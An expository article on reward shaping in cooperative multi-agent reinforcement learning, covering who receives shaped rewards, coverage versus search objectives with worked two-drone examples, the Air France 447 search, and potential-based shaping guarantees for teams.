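# Reward shaping in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning: coverage, search and degenerate team strategies

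## What does it mean to shape the reward of a team?

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards during training to help a learning program find good behaviour sooner than it would from the task's score alone. The practice comes from reinforcement learning with a single learner. It is harder with a team of learners, such as drones surveying a field, robots in a warehouse or characters in a cooperative video game, because the designer has to decide who receives each reward as well as what the reward is for.

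Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its environment and picks an action, the environment changes, and the training procedure records a number, the reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. This total, called the return, is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … , where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that usually makes later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) illustrates the effect of γ with a short corridor where the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching one end. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the agent has no guidance unless it is one step from the goal. With γ = 1, every move is equally good, because the agent can always reach the goal eventually. With γ = 0.9, reaching the goal sooner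 gives a higher return, so training favors the shortest route.

### Several agents, one reward

The standard formal model of a cooperative team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes its fairly simple parts roughly as follows.

- The joint state s is everything true of the world at one moment: where each drone is, how much charge it has, where the target lies.
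- All agents act at once. If agent i picks action aᵢ, the joint action is the list a = (a₁, …, aₙ), and the chances of each possible next state depend on s and a together.
- Each agent gets its own observation, which usually reveals only part of the state. It therefore acts on its history, meaning what it has seen and done so far.
- A function R(s, a) turns the state and the joint action into a single number, the team reward, which is the same for every agent.

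The aim is to find one policy per agent that together maximise the expected value of R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … . Because R depends on the joint action, a drone's flight to a site can be useful or pointless depending on where its partner went, which the drone may be unable to see. Partial observation also makes the number of possible policies very large. If two agents each have two actions and two possible observations per step, each agent can face 15 different histories over four steps. Each agent then has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 deterministic policies, and the pair has about a billion joint policies.

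Amato also distinguishes the agent from the algorithm that trains it. Only the algorithm receives the reward, and after training the agents act on their observations alone. So a designer working in a simulator can base a shaping reward on facts the agents will never observe, such as the true position of a hidden target.

### Events and recipients

People often use the word "reward" for three separate decisions: which events produce reward, which agent receives it, and how the learning algorithm uses it.

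Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, changed only who receives the shaping reward. They used Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game and common benchmark. In one of its layouts, a counter separates two chefs. One can reach the ingredients and the other can reach the pot, so they have to pass everything across the counter. The task gives a reward of 20 for each delivered three-onion soup. The game's built-in shaping adds 3 for putting an ingredient in the pot, 3 for picking up a dish at a useful moment and 5 for picking up a cooked soup.

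That list specifies which events are rewarded, but not which chef receives the reward. The built-in version rewards whichever chef performs the act, so the chef who passes onions across the counter gets nothing when one lands in the pot. Task return is the score on the task itself, excluding shaping rewards. Trained pairs averaged a task return of 65.6 per episode, a little over three soups, when the same shaping rewards were split equally between the chefs, but only 0.4 when the acting chef received the full reward.

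Urgun and Gungor repeated the test on a better reward, which a language model had written and revised. The two versions differed only in how they divided the payment for an ingredient that the cook puts in the pot:

| Version | Cook receives | Supplier receives | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly shared | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Acting chef only | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Under the acting-chef version, the task return again dropped to 0.4, and useful ingredient placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode. The supplier, which received none of the shaping reward, had mostly stopped supplying ingredients. The evidence is limited to five training runs per condition on one two-player layout, but the return fell in every run.

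### What the learning algorithm does with the payments

The simplest arrangement is independent learning: each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm and treats its teammates as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that this is correct when the teammates' policies are frozen and wrong when everybody is learning at once, which is the usual case. An agent's estimate of what an action is worth averages over whatever its teammates were doing when it tried that action. When they change their behaviour, the estimate goes stale. (Independent learning does not imply individual rewards, meaning rewards computed separately for each agent. In Amato's version every independent learner receives the full team reward.)

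Most current methods use centralised training with decentralised execution instead. During training, typically in a simulator, the algorithm may use all agents' observations and actions, and even the true state. Afterwards each agent acts only on its own observations. One family of methods, which includes MAPPO, a multi-agent version of the single-agent algorithm PPO, trains a centralised critic. The critic uses the whole team's information to estimate future return, and this estimate is used to judge each agent's actions. Another family gives each agent its own table or network of action scores and trains these so that a combination of them matches the team's expected return. VDN adds the scores together, while QMIX can combine them with any function that rises when an individual score rises. Each agent can then pick its own top-scoring action, and together these choices form the joint action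 with the highest combined score. However, as Amato notes, the combination can misrepresent tasks where one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same moment. Using more central information also doesn't always improve results. Under mild assumptions centralised critics are theoretically equivalent to independent ones, and in practice the two often perform alike.

Some algorithms keep a separate return for each agent. Others accept only the sum of the individual rewards, which doesn't show how the reward was divided. Both rows of the table above sum to 6, so a learner that uses the sum gets the same signal from both and makes the same updates. Urgun and Gungor therefore limit their finding to learners that keep agents' rewards separate.

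In practice, it is easy to overlook who receives the reward. *EPyMARL 2.0*, a release of a widely used code library for multi-agent learning, can keep individual rewards for independent Q-learning, MAPPO and IPPO (the independent-learning version of PPO), among others, but not for VDN, QMIX or COMA. By default it sums the rewards for every algorithm, so if a designer divides credit carefully among agents and then uses the default settings, the division has no effect. Differences in who receives the reward also make algorithms harder to compare. The robot-production benchmark *AssemblyGrid v1* (2026) includes a small bonus for supporting other robots' work. With IPPO and MAPPO, each robot receives 0.05 times its own support credit, while with QMIX the team receives 0.05 times the average credit, so the algorithms learn from slightly different rewards even though the coefficient is the same.

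When a team receives a single shared reward, the algorithm has to work out which agent's actions, and which moments, produced the result. This is called credit assignment. Designers can shift some of that work into the reward itself, for instance with difference rewards, which give each agent the team reward minus what the team would have received without that agent's contribution.

Sharing a reward is also different from sharing parameters, which means training one network on every agent's data and using it as the policy for all of them. Urgun and Gungor shared parameters but kept the two chefs' rewards separate. Parameter sharing makes better use of the data, but two agents with the same network and the same observations will compute the same action probabilities. To take different roles, they need something that distinguishes them, usually an identity tag appended to each agent's observation,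 as in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Even with tags, one network may be a poor fit for several jobs. *CocoRNA* (2026), a system in which several agents jointly design an RNA molecule, compared shared and separate networks, and its results suggest that sharing constrains agents whose sub-tasks differ.

### Why designers add shaping rewards

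The true reward for most tasks is sparse, meaning that agents receive it only when they succeed. An agent that has never succeeded has nothing to learn from. This problem is worse for a team than for a single agent, because several agents' early, nearly random actions must combine to produce a success before the team receives any reward.

Urgun and Gungor trained agents in two Overcooked kitchen layouts for 409,600 steps per run, the equivalent of 1,024 full episodes. With the delivery reward alone, the final task return was 0.0 in both layouts. Hand-made shaping raised it to 65.6 in one and 194.8 in the other.

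Shaping doesn't always improve final performance, though. In the same study, two agents also played a foraging game in which they had to collect food together within 50 steps. The final score was 0.704 out of 1 with the task reward alone and 0.664 with hand-made shaping, a gap well within the variation between runs. Shaping nearly doubled the average score over the course of training, so the agents learned faster but didn't end up any better.

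Shaping is risky because the agent trains on R + F, the task reward plus the shaping reward, while the designer judges it on R alone (Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*). The agent may therefore learn behavior that raises F without raising R. One restricted form, potential-based shaping, gives the agent only the discounted change in a score that the designer assigns to states, so the agent can't accumulate shaping reward by cycling through the same states. Most bonuses used in practice don't have this form.

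### Coverage, search and two ways to fail

A coverage task scores a team by how much of an area, or how many of a set of sites, it has attended to. If office cleaners are scored by the number of clean rooms, for example, cleaning the same room twice adds nothing. A search task scores a team by whether, or how soon, it finds targets whose positions are unknown. A family searching for lost keys gets no credit for checking the kitchen thoroughly if the keys are in the car.

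A degenerate team strategy is stable joint behaviour that does the real task badly while either satisfying the training reward or being stuck at a poor equilibrium of it. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no single agent can gain by changing its own. For example, if the building manager pays the cleaners for every room they enter, they may settle into walking through all the rooms without cleaning them.

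The dry mops are an example of a wrong optimum, where bad behaviour earns the most reward. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it, back off and touch it again instead of trying to win. Bahrpeyma recounts a similar result from a 1998 experiment, in which a reward meant to encourage a simulated cyclist's progress towards a goal led the learner to ride in circles and collect the reward repeatedly. More training or a stronger algorithm will only make the agent find such loopholes more reliably.

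A team can also fail under a sound reward. When every agent receives the team reward, the best joint policy is always an equilibrium, because no agent can deviate and raise the shared reward above its maximum. But worse equilibria can also exist. Suppose two movers can each lift a piano properly, grip it badly or carry boxes. The pair receives a reward of 10 if both lift properly, −10 if one lifts properly and the other grips badly, because they drop the piano, 5 if both carry boxes, and 0 for any other combination. While the partner is still choosing at random, lifting properly earns an average of (10 − 10 + 0)/3 = 0, and carrying boxes earns (0 + 0 + 5)/3, or about 1.7. So each mover learns to carry boxes. Neither then gains by trying the piano alone, so the pair stays at 5.

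*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same pattern in a small grid world. The best outcome has both agents at position 2, but if one strays to position 1 or 3, they incur a penalty of 10. Staying together at position 4 gives a lower reward but is safer, and standard learners often concentrate there, which is called relative overgeneralisation. Garrido-Merchán lists the general version among the known failures of independent learning: with noisy exploration, agents tend to select the equilibrium that is safer against an unpredictable partner over the one with the higher reward.

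Both problems occur in real training. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) trained two-a-side teams in simulated football. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, they warn that shaping can distort the objective, and that under a team reward, an agent that learns a reasonable policy first may discourage its teammate from exploring, because the exploration would get in its way. The logs can help to distinguish the two problems. At a wrong optimum, the training reward is high but the task return is low. At a poor equilibrium of a sound reward, both are lower than the team could achieve, and the remedy is to change the exploration, the learner or the guidance along the way. Diagnosis is harder with individual rewards because there is no single number whose maximum one could check.

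### Two drones and two sites

A toy problem makes these choices concrete. Two drones each pick one of two sites, A or B. They pick once, at the same time, and may pick the same site.

In the coverage version, the team reward is 3 if at least one drone is at A, plus 1 if at least one drone is at B. Extra drones at the same site do not increase the reward.

In the search version, a single target is at A with probability 3/4 and at B with probability 1/4. A drone that goes to the correct site always finds the target. The team reward is 1 if at least one drone finds the target and 0 otherwise.

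With a single decision, there are no later rewards to discount. The designer must still choose how much reward each drone receives and whether its learning algorithm keeps that reward separate from its partner's.

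## How do coverage and search differ as goals?

If a drone never misses a target at its own site, the two drone problems are the same except for the scale of their rewards. Sending the drones to separate sites earns 4 in the coverage version and always finds the target in the search version. Sending both to A earns 3 in the coverage version and finds the target three times in four in the search version. Dividing the coverage rewards by 4 gives the average search rewards. The two goals differ once a drone can miss a target at its own site.

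### Coverage: only the first visit counts

Suppose site k has value wₖ and the team visits it uₖ times in total. The coverage objective is

F = Σₖ wₖ · [uₖ ≥ 1],

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. So each site counts once, whoever visits it.

*Submodular Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Effective Online Distributed Task Allocation* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of objective for up to five agents on a 30 × 30 grid. Each cell has an information value, and each agent covers the cells within a radius of 1. The team reward at each step is the total value of the cells that at least one agent currently covers, so an agent that stays over a valuable cell keeps earning reward for it. This suits sensors that have to hold a position, but in a one-off survey only newly covered cells should add to the reward.

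F is monotone, meaning that an extra visit never lowers it. It is also submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns: an extra visit is worth no more to a larger set of visits than to a smaller one it contains. In symbols, if S is contained in T, then for any extra visit e,

F(S ∪ {e}) − F(S) ≥ F(T ∪ {e}) − F(T).

Coverage satisfies this inequality. If e goes to a site that T hasn't reached, S hasn't reached it either, and both sides equal that site's value. If T has reached the site, the right-hand side is 0. So a drone sent to A adds 3 to an empty team, 3 to a team with a drone at B, and 0 to a team with a drone at A.

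Submodularity limits how badly a simple method can do. Suppose the designer assigns agents one at a time, each to wherever it adds the most value. *Multi-Agent Discrete Search with Limited Visibility* (Ding and Castañón, 2017) relies on a standard result that this greedy method always reaches at least half of the best possible value when the objective is monotone and submodular. The value it reaches can be close to half. If A is worth 3 and B is worth 2.9, and the first drone can reach both sites but the second can reach only A, the first drone takes A, the second adds nothing, and the total is 3 instead of 5.9.

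Coverage also gives a learner quick feedback, because each new site produces an immediate gain. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity*, train a swarm of drones to map an unknown environment. The main part of the team reward at each step is the number of cells observed for the first time, minus a constant c that discourages stalling. They also penalise near-collisions and overlap between drones' newly observed cells. Ignoring discounting, the main part adds up to the number of cells mapped by the end minus c for every step taken, which is the coverage objective with a time penalty.

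Some coverage tasks, such as patrolling, never finish because a site's value grows back after each visit. In a simple version, the value recovers linearly over L steps, so a return to site k after τ steps is worth wₖ · min(τ/L, 1). Returning immediately earns almost nothing, and waiting longer than L steps adds no further value. The reward therefore depends on when the team visits sites as well as which sites it visits.

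*Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust Regions for Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wijesundara, Baisero and colleagues, 2026) introduces PaxMen, a maze game in which the team earns 1 for each dot it eats and loses 0.025 per step. The dots return only once the team has eaten all of them, so revisiting an empty corridor earns nothing until then. This makes the game closer to a series of one-off coverage tasks than to a patrol.

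### Search: a miss is evidence, but not proof

A search problem starts with a prior, a probability pₖ that the target is at site k, with the probabilities summing to 1. It also needs q, the probability that one look at the right site detects the target. *Multi-Agent Search for a Moving and Camouflaging Target* (2023) calls this the glimpse-detection probability and lets it vary with the type of searcher, the place and the time. With a single q, and looks that fail independently of one another, uₖ looks at the right site all miss with probability (1 − q) raised to the power uₖ. The probability of finding the target by the deadline is then

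P = Σₖ pₖ · (1 − (1 − q)^uₖ).

Ding and Castañón maximise this objective, but let q differ between sites. The j-th look at site k adds pₖ · q · (1 − q)^(j−1), so each look there is worth less than the one before. Search is therefore monotone and submodular too, and Ding and Castañón prove that this still holds when agents have different sensors. Setting q = 1 turns P into the coverage formula with pₖ in place of wₖ. Returns diminish faster in coverage, where a site has no value left after one visit, than in search, where each look multiplies the site's remaining value by 1 − q.

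Each miss also changes where the target is likely to be. After one unsuccessful look at site k, Bayes' rule gives

new pₖ = pₖ(1 − q) / (1 − pₖq), and for every other site j, new pⱼ = pⱼ / (1 − pₖq).

The searched site becomes less likely and the others become more likely, but the searched site reaches zero only if q = 1.

The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in June 2009, shows how useful this can be. Two ships spent 31 days listening for the flight recorders' acoustic beacons and heard nothing. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe the probability map they later made for the French investigators. They estimated that a ship passing within 1,730 metres of the wreck had a 0.77 chance of detecting at least one beacon, allowing for crash damage. They therefore kept the locations within that range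 of the ships' paths on the map, but multiplied their probabilities by 0.23 and rescaled the map. Because they doubted that the beacons had worked, they also made a second map that assumed both had failed.

The 2011 search found the wreck after a week, in a high-probability area of the second map. The ships had missed it in 2009, although their search "did indeed cover the location of the wreck" (Stone, 2014, *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*). Scored by coverage of that area, the 2009 search would therefore count as a success. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, points out that searchers who had treated the area as ruled out would not have found the wreck.

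The case also shows a weakness in the formula for P, which assumes that looks fail independently. When investigators tested a recovered beacon with a charged battery, it gave no signal. If both beacons were dead, as Stone and colleagues think likely, a third ship with the same listening equipment would not have helped. Two drones with identical cameras have the same problem when the target is under a tree.

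False alarms give searchers another reason to check a cell twice. *Mobile Target Search with Imperfect Perception* (Zhang, Liang and Liu, 2026) models sensors that can both miss a target and report one that isn't there. Suppose a cell has a 10% chance of holding the target, and the sensor raises an alarm 90% of the time when the target is there and 10% of the time when it isn't. One alarm raises the probability to only 50%, and a second, independent alarm raises it to 90%. In their model, the updated belief about a cell depends on how many searchers cover it and how many report a target, so overlapping views provide information that a coverage score would ignore.

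### By the deadline, or as soon as possible?

"Find the target" can mean maximising the probability of detection by a deadline or minimising the expected time to detection, and the two can call for different plans. Suppose the target is at a nearby site with probability 0.4 or a distant site with probability 0.6. One drone with a perfect sensor can reach the nearby site in one hour or the distant site, which is in the opposite direction, in three. With a three-hour deadline, the drone should fly to the distant site. To minimise expected time with no deadline, it should visit the nearby site first, which takes 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.4 hours on average, compared with 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 7 = 4.6 hours if it starts at the distant site. *Provable Methods for Searching with an Imperfect Sensor* (2024) plans routes that maximise the probability of detection, and its key theorem does not hold when the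 aim is to minimise expected time.

Designers often mix the two aims by making the reward for a find shrink with time. Farjadnasab and Sirouspour (2024), in *Cooperative and Asynchronous Transformer-Based Mission Planning for heterogeneous teams of mobile robots*, simulate fast explorer robots and slower rescuers looking for a target in cluttered rooms. When a rescuer reaches the target at step t of an episode with h steps, every robot receives 300(1 − 0.9t/h). With h = 200, a rescue at step 20 pays 273 and one at step 180 pays 57. If T is the time of the rescue, the average reward works out as

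300 × [0.1 × P(T ≤ h) + 0.9 × (1 − E[min(T, h)]/h)].

So a tenth of the weight goes to succeeding before time runs out and nine tenths to the average time saved. A discount factor below 1 would also favour early finds, but here it is exactly 1, so only the reward favours them.

### Why the search reward is sparse and shared

The true reward in search is zero until an agent finds a target. Suppose a 900-cell grid has one target, equally likely to be in any cell, and a look at the target's cell detects it with probability q = 0.5. A drone that looks once at each of 100 different cells collects 100 coverage rewards. Its chance of finding the target is 100 × 0.5/900, or 1 in 18, so on average 17 flights out of 18 earn no search reward. A single result is also weak evidence of whether the drone chose well where to look, because it can find nothing at the likeliest site or find a target at an unlikely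 one.

In a search task, every agent should be rewarded when one finds the target, because the goal needs only one finder. Unsuccessful looks contribute too. If the target is at A or B and a drone with a perfect sensor sees nothing at A, the team knows that the target is at B. Following this logic, Farjadnasab and Sirouspour give every robot 100(1 − 0.9t/h) when the team first locates the target, in addition to the rescue reward. Even robots that spent the episode in the wrong rooms receive it. Each robot loses 0.05 whenever it moves to a new cell and gets no bonus for exploring, so these penalties are the only rewards until the team locates the target.

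### Solving the two-drone problem

Here, one planner chooses both drones' destinations for the team. Drones that choose for themselves may behave differently, depending on who receives the reward. In the coverage version, the team scores 4 by splitting up and 3 by sending both drones to A.

In the search version, each look at the correct site succeeds with probability q. Splitting puts exactly one drone at the correct site wherever the target is, so it succeeds with probability q. Doubling up on A succeeds with probability 0.75(2q − q²). This is higher than q when 0.75(2 − q) > 1, or q < 2/3. At q = 0.5, splitting succeeds with probability 0.5 and doubling up with probability 0.5625.

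The value of each successive look at q = 0.5 shows why:

| Look | Added probability of finding the target |
|---|---|
| First at A | 0.375 |
| Second at A | 0.1875 |
| First at B | 0.125 |
| Third at A | 0.094 |
| Second at B | 0.0625 |

A second look at A adds more to the chance of finding the target than a first look at B, so both drones should start at A. If both miss, the probability that the target is at A falls from 0.75 to 0.1875/0.4375, or about 0.43. The drones should then split up, because splitting succeeds with probability 0.5 in the next round, against 0.43 for sending both to B and 0.32 for sending both to A. If they split and miss, the probability that the target is at A stays at 0.43 because each site has been searched once more, so splitting remains best in every later round.

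Over two rounds, this plan finds the target with probability 0.781, compared with 0.75 for splitting twice. Splitting first and doubling up second also gives 0.781, because the team again looks three times at A and once at B. The order affects only how quickly the team finds the target. Doubling up first and splitting afterwards takes 1.875 rounds on average, while always splitting takes 2. Always doubling up on A would fail in one case out of four, because the drones would never find a target at B.

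A penalty for overlap therefore suits one-off coverage, where a second visit is worth nothing, at least while there are enough sites for every agent. In this search problem, any penalty above 0.0625 for sharing a site makes splitting score higher in the first round and lowers the chance of an immediate find. Song and Teneketzis, whose earlier model Ding and Castañón generalise, went further and did not allow two agents to search the same location at the same time. Under that rule, the two drones could do no better than 0.75 over two rounds.

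The size of the mistake depends on whether the drones miss independently. If the second drone always misses when the first one does, doubling up at q = 0.5 succeeds with probability only 0.375, and splitting up is better for every q above zero.

### When is area covered a good stand-in for search?

Area covered is an attractive training reward for search because the team receives it at every step. It exactly matches the real goal when the target stays still and is equally likely to be anywhere, and the sensor never misses. Under these conditions, a team that has looked at 40% of the area has a 40% chance of having found the target.

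An uneven prior is the easiest departure to fix, since the designer can weight each cell by its probability, but an unreliable sensor is harder. If the detection probability q is the same everywhere, a first look at site j is more likely to find the target than a second look at site k only if pⱼ > pₖ(1 − q). The second look at k should come first only if k is more than ten times as likely as j with a 90% sensor, or more than twice as likely with a 50% sensor. Area covered is therefore still a decent guide when the sensor is good and the prior is fairly flat.

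Under a uniform prior, new area covered ranks plans correctly during the first pass, even with a poor sensor, because checking an unseen cell is always more likely to find the target than rechecking a seen one. At q = 0.5, the team has a 50% chance of having found the target after that pass. A second pass would raise the chance to 75%, but a reward based on new area gives no reward for it. In *Search Games with Predictions* (2024), a hider picks a box and a searcher opens boxes with imperfect detection. One optimal strategy for the searcher is to draw an order of boxes at random, with the same probabilities as for a perfect sensor, and then repeat that order indefinitely.

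Coverage and search differ when the target moves, even if the sensor is perfect. If a drone clears site A and the target has a 20% chance of switching sites before the next round, the probability that the target is at A rises from 0% to 20%. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that unpredictable target movement increases the searchers' total uncertainty between looks, unless they already consider every cell equally likely. Search then starts to resemble patrolling, because the target may have moved to places the team has already checked.

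These conditions help in comparing published rewards, including the one in Search and Rescue, a benchmark that Wijesundara and colleagues also use. The team earns a reward of 1 the first time it detects each target, and by default this reward shrinks as the episode goes on. A searcher detects a target when it is close enough and has the target in its view cone.

| Task | What the team earns reward for | Can checking an empty place again pay off? |
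|---|---|---|
| Drone mapping (Karakasis and Saad) | Newly observed cells | No |
| PaxMen (Wijesundara and colleagues) | Dots eaten | Only after the dots return |
| Search and Rescue (Wijesundara and colleagues) | New detections, with more for early ones | Yes, if the targets move |
| Indoor rescue (Farjadnasab and Sirouspour) | Locating and reaching the target, with more for doing so early | Hardly, because the target stays still and the robots detect it when it is in view |

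Neither search task in the table includes a sensor that can miss a target in its view. Good results on these tasks are therefore weak evidence that a reward for spreading out would also work with an unreliable sensor, where the best plan may send two drones to the same place.

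## Which added rewards leave the team's goal intact?

A shaping reward leaves the goal intact if the policies that are best with it are also best without it. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one form of shaping always has this property. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), its potential, and each step from s to s′ earns the agent an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor that the learner already uses. Broadly, the agent gains by moving to a state with a higher score and loses by moving back.

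### Why going in circles earns nothing

Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The first step adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The potentials of later states cancel in the same way, so only the first and last potentials remain. After T steps the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so shaping subtracts the same number from every policy's return and doesn't change which policy has the highest return.

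Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 for delivering a box, which ends the task, and γ = 0.9. To encourage it to pick the box up, the designer could add a bonus of 3 for every pick-up. But the robot can put the box down and pick it up again. The designer could instead set Φ = 3 while the robot holds the box and Φ = 0 otherwise. Picking up the box then earns 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, each further step of holding it costs 0.3, and letting go costs 3. Picking it up and putting it straight down is worth 2.7 − 0.9 × 3 = 0. The discounted totals are:

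| What the robot does | Task reward alone | With the +3 bonus | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the box, carries it for a step, delivers it | 8.1 | 11.1 | 8.1 |
| Picks it up and puts it down forever | 0 | 15.8 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bonus lets the robot earn more by handling the box in a loop than by delivering it. If the added reward comes from the potential instead, some steps of the loop still earn a positive reward, but the robot can't raise its total by looping.

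Bahrpeyma states the theorem's converse: no other shaping reward that depends only on the transition is safe in every environment. Other bonuses can still be harmless in a particular task. If the robot could pick up each box only once, it couldn't collect the +3 repeatedly for the same box, although the bonus might still lead it to fetch a box that it should have left alone.

The theorem guarantees only that a potential leaves the team's goal intact, and the potential may not help learning at all. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for simple table-based Q-learning, this shaping has the same effect as starting the value estimates at Φ instead of zero. A potential is therefore a first guess about which states are good, and a bad guess slows learning. The theory is an even less reliable guide with neural networks. Bahrpeyma describes experiments in which adding a constant to every potential measurably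 changed how well the shaping worked, although in theory this changes nothing that matters.

### What happens when the episode ends

Most training uses episodes of limited length, so the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't vanish. If episodes can end in states with different potentials, this term gives the agent a reason to prefer some final states over others.

In a search, this can reward delay. Suppose γ = 1, finding the target earns 10 and ends the episode, and the designer sets Φ to 0.1 for each cell the team has covered. A team that finds the target after covering 20 cells gets 10 + 2 = 12, while a team that finds it after covering 80 gets 10 + 8 = 18.

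The usual remedy, from Grześ (2017), is to set the potential of every final state to zero. The last step then subtracts everything the shaping has added, and both teams end up with 10. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) analyses the same leftover term for episodes that can end at different times and in different states, such as a search that ends when something is found.

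*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that setting final potentials to zero gives every episode that misses the goal the same return, so comparing whole episodes doesn't show the learner which one came closer. The paper's method keeps non-zero final potentials to speed up learning, even though this may change the best policy.

Setting the terminal potential to zero also means that potential-based shaping can't favor one choice over another in the two-drone problem. Each drone chooses once and the episode ends, so every choice earns the same shaping reward, −Φ(s₀). Potentials can guide drones only through a sequence of steps, such as the flight to a site.

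### From one agent to a team

In a team, one agent's best policy depends on what the others do, so the question is whether shaping preserves the equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that potential-based shaping does. If all agents but agent i keep their policies fixed, shaping changes agent i's return by −Φᵢ(s₀) whatever it does. Its best replies to the others therefore stay the same, and so do the equilibria. The proof treats one agent at a time, so it holds however many agents receive shaping, and each can have its own potential.

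*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that, for games in which each player has its own reward, there may be an environment in which shaping that isn't potential-based changes the equilibria.

The potentials must depend on the state and not on the other agents' actions. Garrido-Merchán shows that adding another kind of term can change the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, though both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. If each player receives the sum of the two rewards, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium, which a designer may well want.

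For a team with a shared reward, the theorem means that the best joint policy remains an equilibrium, but any poor equilibria remain too. The two movers who settled for carrying boxes would still gain nothing by trying the piano alone. No potential can remove that equilibrium, though in a task with several steps a potential may steer the learners away from it.

### Shaping can still change what the team learns

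A single Q-learner with a table of values and enough exploration eventually finds an optimal policy, so shaping mainly affects how long that takes. A team of independent learners settles at one of several equilibria, depending on what the agents happen to try early on. Shaping one agent's reward changes what it tries and therefore what its teammates experience.

Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small game for two agents. The first agent decides whether to take a safe route, which earns 9, or to enter a state where both agents must pick the same one of two actions. Matching earns 10 and failing to match earns −10. The equilibria are the safe route and the two ways of matching. They trained pairs of Q-learners 100 times, for 100,000 episodes each, under four conditions:

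| Shaping | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | The best outcome, 10, in 72% of cases |
| Potential that favours matching | The best outcome in 100% of cases |
| Potential that favours mismatching | The safe route, and the best outcome in 0% of cases |
| Bonuses that aren't potential-based, including 30 for a mismatch | Mismatching |

In the third row, the potential was highest at the mismatch state, but the agents didn't learn to mismatch, because the shaping cancels out over the episode and the −10 still counts in full. The guarantee didn't stop the potential from spoiling their early attempts to coordinate, though, and they retreated to the safe route. They settled within about 10,000 episodes, while unshaped agents took 29,000, so fast convergence doesn't show that a potential is helping. In the last row, the bonus of 30 more than offset the penalty, so mismatching became the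 most rewarding thing to do.

The game is tiny, and the people who designed the helpful potential already knew the answer. Still, the game separates shaping that changes the goal from shaping that keeps the goal but changes which solution the team finds, which is hard to do in larger tasks.

### Same goal, different habits

If shaping influences which solution a team settles on, agents trained with different shaping may struggle to work together even when they share a goal. Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, tested this in three Overcooked kitchens, using zero-shot coordination, in which agents work with unfamiliar partners without further training. The partners had the same task reward as the agents being tested but had trained with randomly chosen shaping. Six weights, each between 0 and 10, set the partners'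 bonuses for putting ingredients in a pot, picking up dishes, picking up soup, and being near the dishes, a pot or the soup.

The baseline was TrajeDi, a method designed for unfamiliar partners. It trains a varied population of agents, plus one agent that learns to play well with all of them. Powell and colleagues also combined several such agents, each from its own population, and let them vote on every action. In one version all the populations had the same shaping. In another, each of ten populations had different weights, spread evenly over the possible range. The average task rewards with unfamiliar partners were:

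| Kitchen | Single agent | Voting agents, same shaping | Voting agents, varied shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random3 | 20.6 | 67.4 | 131.4 |
| Random0_Medium | 15.0 | 36.2 | 58.7 |
| Unident_S | 22.5 | 35.8 | 69.7 |

Voting helps by itself, so the relevant comparison is between the last two columns. Varying the shaping reward raised the score by 62% in one kitchen and by 95% in the other two. TrajeDi already encourages variety among policies, but variety under one shaping reward evidently didn't prepare the agents for partners trained under another.

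Shaping seems to select conventions, such as who fetches the dishes and where agents hand over onions. The study can't fully establish this because its bonuses aren't potential-based. Some partners may have learned to stand near the soup for its own sake, in which case the problem would be a changed goal and not just an unfamiliar convention. Repeating the experiment with potential-based bonuses would help distinguish these explanations.

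### A potential for coverage

Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran (2021), in *Shaping Advice in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed a potential for a simple coverage task. A group of N agents has to occupy N landmarks. The agents earn a reward only when one reaches a landmark, and lose some when they collide. The designers anchor each agent to its own landmark, so that agent j always has the same target Lⱼ within an episode. The potential is

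Φ = α · exp(−β · Σⱼ distance(agent j, Lⱼ)),

where α sets the size of the shaping and β sets how quickly it fades with distance. It rises as the agents approach their own landmarks.

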